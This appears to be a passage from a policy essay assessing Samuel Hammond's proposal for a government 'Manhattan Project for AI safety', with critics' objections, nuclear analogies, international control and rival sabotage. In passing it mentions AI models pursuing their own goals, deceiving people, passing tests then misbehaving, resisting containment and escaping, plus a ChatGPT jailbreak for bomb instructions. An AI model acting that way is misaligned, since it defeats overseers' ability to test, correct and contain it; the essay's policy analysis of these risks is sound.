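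The Congressional Research Service adds that developers can decline to take part, that 30 days may be too short to find a danger, and that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models would attract attackers. It also describes an apparent shift in federal policy from aligning AI with human values toward protecting AI from outside threats. A test designed to measure hacking skill could fail to detect a model that pursues its own goals, which is Hammond's central concern.

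Outsiders cannot judge how well the program works. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the rules but did not disclose the document, the tests or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). In mid-October, the rules were still unpublished and outsiders could not tell which models they covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). OpenAI has said it will comply. But the NSA's deputy director would not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

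The program may also not be entirely voluntary. Conner calls it a de facto licensing system, and the former White House adviser Dean Ball wrote in June that the order laid the groundwork for one. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities, which other companies presumably know. The government therefore has some of the compulsory power Hammond wanted, but uses it case by case, without the published tiers that would let a company know in advance what it may do.

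Progress on the rest of Hammond's list is uneven. The government has not built air-gapped data centers for frontier training. Instead, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs the security agencies to help companies protect their own. For outside scientists, the National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024, which gives academics computing time, data and some models. The computing time helps them study open-weight models but does not let them examine the weights of closed ones. The Genesis platform most closely resembles Hammond's government cloud, since agencies can use it to train models on sensitive data.

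In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year and require frontier developers to hire licensed outside auditors. The auditors would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate, which is stricter than checking that it follows its own policy. In exchange, the bill would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Transformer's Shakeel Hashim called it the most serious AI safety bill so far but doubted that it would pass, since House Democrats planned to oppose it and Republican leaders were skeptical.

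### Hammond on the race projects

Hammond has rejected the kind of project the Commission seemed to want. While Congress was debating Trump's 2025 tax bill, he gave an interview for the Center for Humane Technology's *The Narrow Path*. When a host said he had called for a Manhattan Project for AI, Hammond corrected him: "the piece I wrote was a Manhattan Project for AI safety." He said a secret government site that built an AI in a giant data center would be "very dangerous". He also thought it would slow the country down, because companies would move much faster than the Defense Department.

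Hammond did not explain the danger, and his own plan was open to some of the same criticism. In his post for the Foundation for American Innovation, he proposed that the data centers for red projects also be "top secret". Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to notice a mistake, and a model that escapes is dangerous even if, as Hammond could reply, it was trained for study rather than for use against a rival.

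In 2023 Hammond expected public money to put the government years ahead of the companies. By 2025, as his remark about speed shows, he expected the companies to stay ahead. Their spending since then suggests that he was right to change his mind.

He had also become less worried about alignment. He told the hosts that the most powerful language models were "vastly more aligned and controllable" than those of two or three years earlier, and that ordinary access controls could provide much of the needed protection without a full understanding of models' internal workings. When a host objected that a recent OpenAI model deceived people more than its predecessors, Hammond replied that such problems could be overcome. If he was right, a government crash program for interpretability was less urgent than he had argued in 2023. The November 2026 reports of internal models that resist containment are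 evidence against his view.

Hammond's first recommendation was to do "whatever it takes" to keep the American and Western lead in AI. He favored limits on chip exports and faster permits for power plants and data centers. He also wanted stricter oversight of AI labs and more safety rules for developing powerful AGI, but wanted the government to remove old regulations in most other industries.

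## What critics said and how far it applies

Some critics doubt that a crash program could make AI safe, and this objection applies to Hammond's plan. Others fear that a program to outrun China would provoke a conflict. That objection applies to plans like the Commission's, but it applies to Hammond's only if other governments would mistake his project for an attempt to outrun China.

### An unclear goal

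In a July 2023 Vox article, *Panic about overhyped AI risk*, Kaushik and Korda opposed a crash project because "ten thousand researchers have ten thousand different ideas" about what AI safety means and how to achieve it. Both worked at the Federation of American Scientists, Korda on nuclear weapons.

Kaushik and Korda were thinking of people who misuse a model, while Hammond worried mainly about a model that pursues its own goals. A project could solve one of these problems without solving the other. The examples in Kaushik and Korda's article show how wide the disagreement is. As an example of a real danger, they report that one of them tricked ChatGPT into explaining how to make a fertilizer bomb and turn it into a dirty bomb. Their example of hype is a story about an Air Force drone that attacked its operator in a simulation, which an official later described as only a thought exercise.

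The atomic bomb was a much more definite target than AI safety. After Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann observed fission in 1938, scientists in Germany, France, Russia, Japan, Britain and the United States realized that a bomb might be possible, according to *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”*. They still had to separate the rare uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, make enough plutonium, and get the plutonium to detonate, but these problems were clearly defined, though hard. It was also clear what would count as success, and the test explosion in New Mexico in July 1945 proved that the bomb worked.

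Alignment has no such test, since a model can behave well in every examination and badly afterwards. Byrd (2024), in *A+AI*, a survey of threats from AI and possible remedies, adds that nobody can yet define alignment. Byrd uses the word to mean having goals compatible with human wellbeing, which is harder to define than doing what developers and users intend. A project that adopted the narrower meaning would have a clearer goal, but it would still need a way to tell whether it had succeeded.

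But the builders of the bomb were less sure how to make it than the comparison suggests. A contributor to *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that nobody could predict when a bomb would be ready until experiments had established the critical mass, the amount of material needed to sustain a chain reaction. Early estimates of that amount differed by a factor of ten, which implied anything from one year to ten. Even after the experiments, separating uranium with electromagnets seemed likely to take three years, with about an even chance of success. The Army responded by paying for several methods at once.

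Disagreement about how to achieve AI safety is not a major obstacle to a crash program, but it is a reason to fund competing approaches. It is more serious if people disagree about what AI safety means, because the program's director could not then tell which approach was working best.

Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023), which appeared ten days after Hammond's essay, called for a "San Francisco Project" and conceded that nobody had any idea how to align an AI with social values. The author saw this as a reason for urgency. This lack of knowledge is a good reason to do research, but it gives a government little basis for deciding how much research to fund or what kind.

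Byrd, of Indiana University, quotes Hammond and supports a crash project. He thinks Kaushik and Korda's objection has some truth but is not fatal. He would start with a fairly small team, including philosophers, to work out what needs doing, and then expand quickly.

The expansion would be enormous. The original Manhattan Project employed about 40,500 people at its peak, not counting construction workers, and Byrd thinks an AI version would need thousands or tens of thousands of researchers to have much effect. He guessed in 2024 that the world had about 500 AI safety researchers and between 50,000 and 100,000 other AI researchers. He also cites a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others that large technology companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. If staff numbers followed budgets, there would be one safety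 researcher for every two others:

50,000 ÷ 2 = 25,000

100,000 ÷ 2 = 50,000

The field would have to grow to between 50 and 100 times its size. Nearly all of the new staff would be new to the problem, so the founding team's decisions would shape most of the world's safety research. Byrd does not say how anyone would know that the team had finished. Philosophers have argued about human wellbeing for more than two thousand years, and the team would have three years before the weak AGI that Hammond forecast.

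Hammond partly answered this objection in his post for the Foundation for American Innovation. He suggested paying for research through competitions, projects in the style of DARPA (the Pentagon's agency for speculative research), and temporary organizations that each work on one of the more tractable problems. None of these requires everyone to agree on one meaning of safety. He also wrote that he did not expect anyone to perfect a superintelligence in the lab. He wanted the government to learn early what large models could do, and a team doesn't need a theory of alignment to find out whether a model can break into a secure network.

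The objection applies more strongly to the compulsory parts of his plan, because a regulator needs a single definition of safety that will hold up in court, while researchers can work with many. Officials would have to decide which training runs were dangerous enough to require a government facility, and a company they ruled against would want to know what the danger was.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

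Kaushik and Korda also reject the nuclear comparison. Nuclear weapons have no use except to cause or threaten destruction, and only states can use them. AI includes everything from social media algorithms to medical diagnosis, and private citizens can use it easily. In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024), Daniel Poneman, a former deputy energy secretary, notes that AI know-how and investment are mostly in private hands, and thinks it is too late for governments to monopolize the technology. He mentions a $14 quadrillion estimate of the business opportunity, though he allows that it may be wildly overstated.

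Hammond had already conceded that the analogy was imperfect, and his plan assumes that the companies have the expertise. Poneman's point matters more for how compulsion would affect the companies. In 1942 no company was selling atomic energy, so the Army did not have to take over anyone's main business. If a government moved a leading lab's largest training runs into its own buildings, it would take control of the work the company's value depends on.

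Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes central control of computing in general. He argues that a government that decides who may run the most powerful computers gains a dangerous amount of power and holds back useful inventions, while rival countries keep building their own machines. This is an argument against licensing and global controls, so it applies mainly to the red tier of Hammond's plan. The testbeds and the government cloud would add computers without restricting anyone else's.

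An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) recommends that policymakers focus on norms of responsible behavior instead of trying to lock down AI development. Its suggestions include requiring companies to assess risks and holding countries responsible for what their companies do. Hammond's orange tier, with its audits and safety tests, is close to this, but his red tier again conflicts with the advice.

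Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks that nuclear analogies have misdirected AI policy but finds one useful. The US president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that other people might use to harm millions, so each bears enormous responsibility. Gibbons adds that the harm from AI comes later and less directly, when people misuse a released model on a large scale.

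Hammond's plan would take some of these decisions away from company heads, but he did not say how many officials would have to approve a dangerous training run. Some nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to approve a launch, and a red site could adopt the same rule. The air gap protects the world from a model only until the company releases it, so safety tests would have to prevent most of the harm that Gibbons describes.

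### National or international control

Byrd's other condition was international control. He suggested running the project through the network of AI safety institutes that ten countries and the European Union agreed in May 2024 to form. He thought the American institute was poorly suited to run it, partly because it belonged to one country and partly because its parent agency mainly sets standards.

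*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had already sketched an international version, and cited Hammond's essay as an example of safety research on an ambitious scale. Its proposed "AI Safety Project" would resemble CERN or ITER, the international fusion experiment in France. The project would have large computers and its own engineers, recruit leading experts from inside and outside the field, and study AI companies' models by agreement with the companies. The US and British governments, the leading labs and nonprofit groups would probably start it. Other countries would join later, so that developers everywhere would recognize its findings.

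Ho and colleagues see access to models as one of two main problems. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI and knew the companies' position well. Companies may refuse to let outsiders in because a participant could copy a model's weights, use its outputs to imitate it, or learn enough about its design to rebuild it. Ho and colleagues suggest limiting membership and giving each researcher only the access that the work requires. Someone who tests a model's behavior can use it remotely, while interpretability researchers need the weights but may be able to work on older, less sensitive models.

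The other problem is that a central project could draw safety researchers away from the labs, where they can see how developers build the models and can object when something looks wrong. Ho and colleagues propose joint appointments, but leave open whether a separate project is the best way to make progress.

Hammond's national project handles both problems better. It could compel companies to provide access, and the companies' own staff would work at the government sites. It would also avoid relying on older models, which may not be capable of the deception Hammond wanted to catch. But other countries would have less reason to trust the results, and no say in whether the United States built a model that could endanger them too.

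Hammond argued from history for starting at home, and the history partly supports him. He traced the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to a report named after two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. Its contributors included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. They proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant, while individual countries did the safer work. This division between dangerous and safer work resembles Hammond's tiers, and the contributors could make it because they had learned from the Manhattan Project which steps toward a bomb were difficult.

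Later events support him less. President Truman's representative, Bernard Baruch, changed the plan before presenting it to the United Nations in June 1946. The Soviet Union objected that the United States would keep its bombs while the new controls were being set up, and it distrusted inspectors from a body it considered biased. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites, but it does not own the dangerous plants, as the authority proposed in 1946 would have.

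The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded fifteen years after the Army took over the bomb project in 1942. On that schedule, a project begun in 2023 would lead to an international body in 2038, about seven years after the date Hammond cited for strong AGI. The American monopoly on the bomb also made agreement harder, because the Soviet Union had to trust a rival that was already armed. Other governments would be in a similar position if an American project reached superintelligence first.

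Hammond's choice to start with domestic policy has some recent support. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast on nuclear policy, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI domestically is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. But a country can govern its AI companies without first building a model more powerful than theirs, so their argument supports Hammond's disclosure rules and audits more than his government training runs.

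### Would a rival know the difference?

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, warned that a Manhattan Project approach to the AI race could backfire, according to Nolan (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, objects to race projects. They argue that China would not stand by while the United States built a superintelligence. It could sabotage the work, starting with cyberattacks on training runs and going as far as physical attacks on data centers. They expect this threat to deter any country from trying to pull far ahead, and call this deterrence "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

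Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang give two reasons a rival might attack an AI project, whatever the project is for. The project may give its owner a decisive military advantage if it succeeds, and it endangers everyone if its staff lose control of the AI. Both reasons apply to a project like Hammond's, even if it is sincerely meant to improve safety. A rival would have good grounds to fear a loss of control, and would also have reason to fear the military advantage, since a government that learns to control a superintelligence can also use it.

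Chinese intelligence would probably see much the same signs whether or not the project was about safety: huge orders for chips and electrical equipment, well-known researchers moving to guarded sites, and a drop in publications. *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* recounts that physicists in Germany, Russia and Japan detected the original Manhattan Project when they noticed that their American colleagues had stopped publishing and worked out why. The secrecy Hammond wanted for the red sites would not hide the project's existence from China, but it would hide the research, which is the only thing that could show the project was about safety. His July 2023 statement that the United States should aim to develop AGI first would not help convince China of that either.

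The air gap would make remote sabotage harder but not impossible. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, whose control systems had no internet connection. Better protection against hackers could also leave a frightened rival with only the more violent options.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky cofounded, considers a "US National Project" in which the US government races to build superintelligence and then uses it to control AI development around the world. The institute thinks this could lead to war, permanent rule by a small group, or loss of control over the AI, and prefers an internationally agreed halt.

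The danger of losing control applies directly to Hammond's red sites, as he admitted. The other two dangers depend more on what the government does with its models. Hammond's project differs most clearly from the one the institute describes in that he never proposed using the models to stop other countries' AI programs. But to confirm that the United States wouldn't do this, a rival would have to wait and see what it did with a working superintelligence, and by then it would be too late to respond.

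Governments have misjudged a rival's program before. According to a 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the American effort to build the bomb rested partly on fear of a German one. But Hitler had decided against a crash program in June 1942, after advisers estimated that a bomb would take three or four years, too late to affect the war. Chinese officials could similarly misjudge a secret American safety project, and might start a race in response.

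An article in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, opposes a second Manhattan Project on the ground that outpacing rivals does not make anyone safe. This objection has little force against a plan whose purpose is safety. The article also says that wartime secrecy suppressed atomic scientists' objections to the military use of their work, and this concern does apply to Hammond's plan. A researcher at a top-secret site who thought the next training run was too dangerous would have few people to tell. Hammond's project would need protected dissent just as much as the centralized AGI project for which Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse proposed it.

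Inspections could help a rival tell the two kinds of project apart. Ho and colleagues note that large training runs need so much computing that other countries may detect them, and that automated monitoring might allow closer checks without exposing secrets. But they warn that states often fail to agree on verification, as happened with the Biological Weapons Convention. Hammond's plan has no role for foreign inspectors, and its secrecy rules would make it difficult to add such a role.

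The project could also share some of its results. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists suggests that adversaries exchange technology that makes AI safer, much as Americans and Soviets shared expertise in restricting access to nuclear weapons. A race project could do this too, but would be reluctant to share anything that helped its rival build better models. If Judd Rosenblatt is right that the best alignment research also makes models more capable, a safety project would have the same problem with its most valuable findings. Giving China a method for detecting that a model is trying to escape would be safer than giving it a method for training models to follow complicated instructions.
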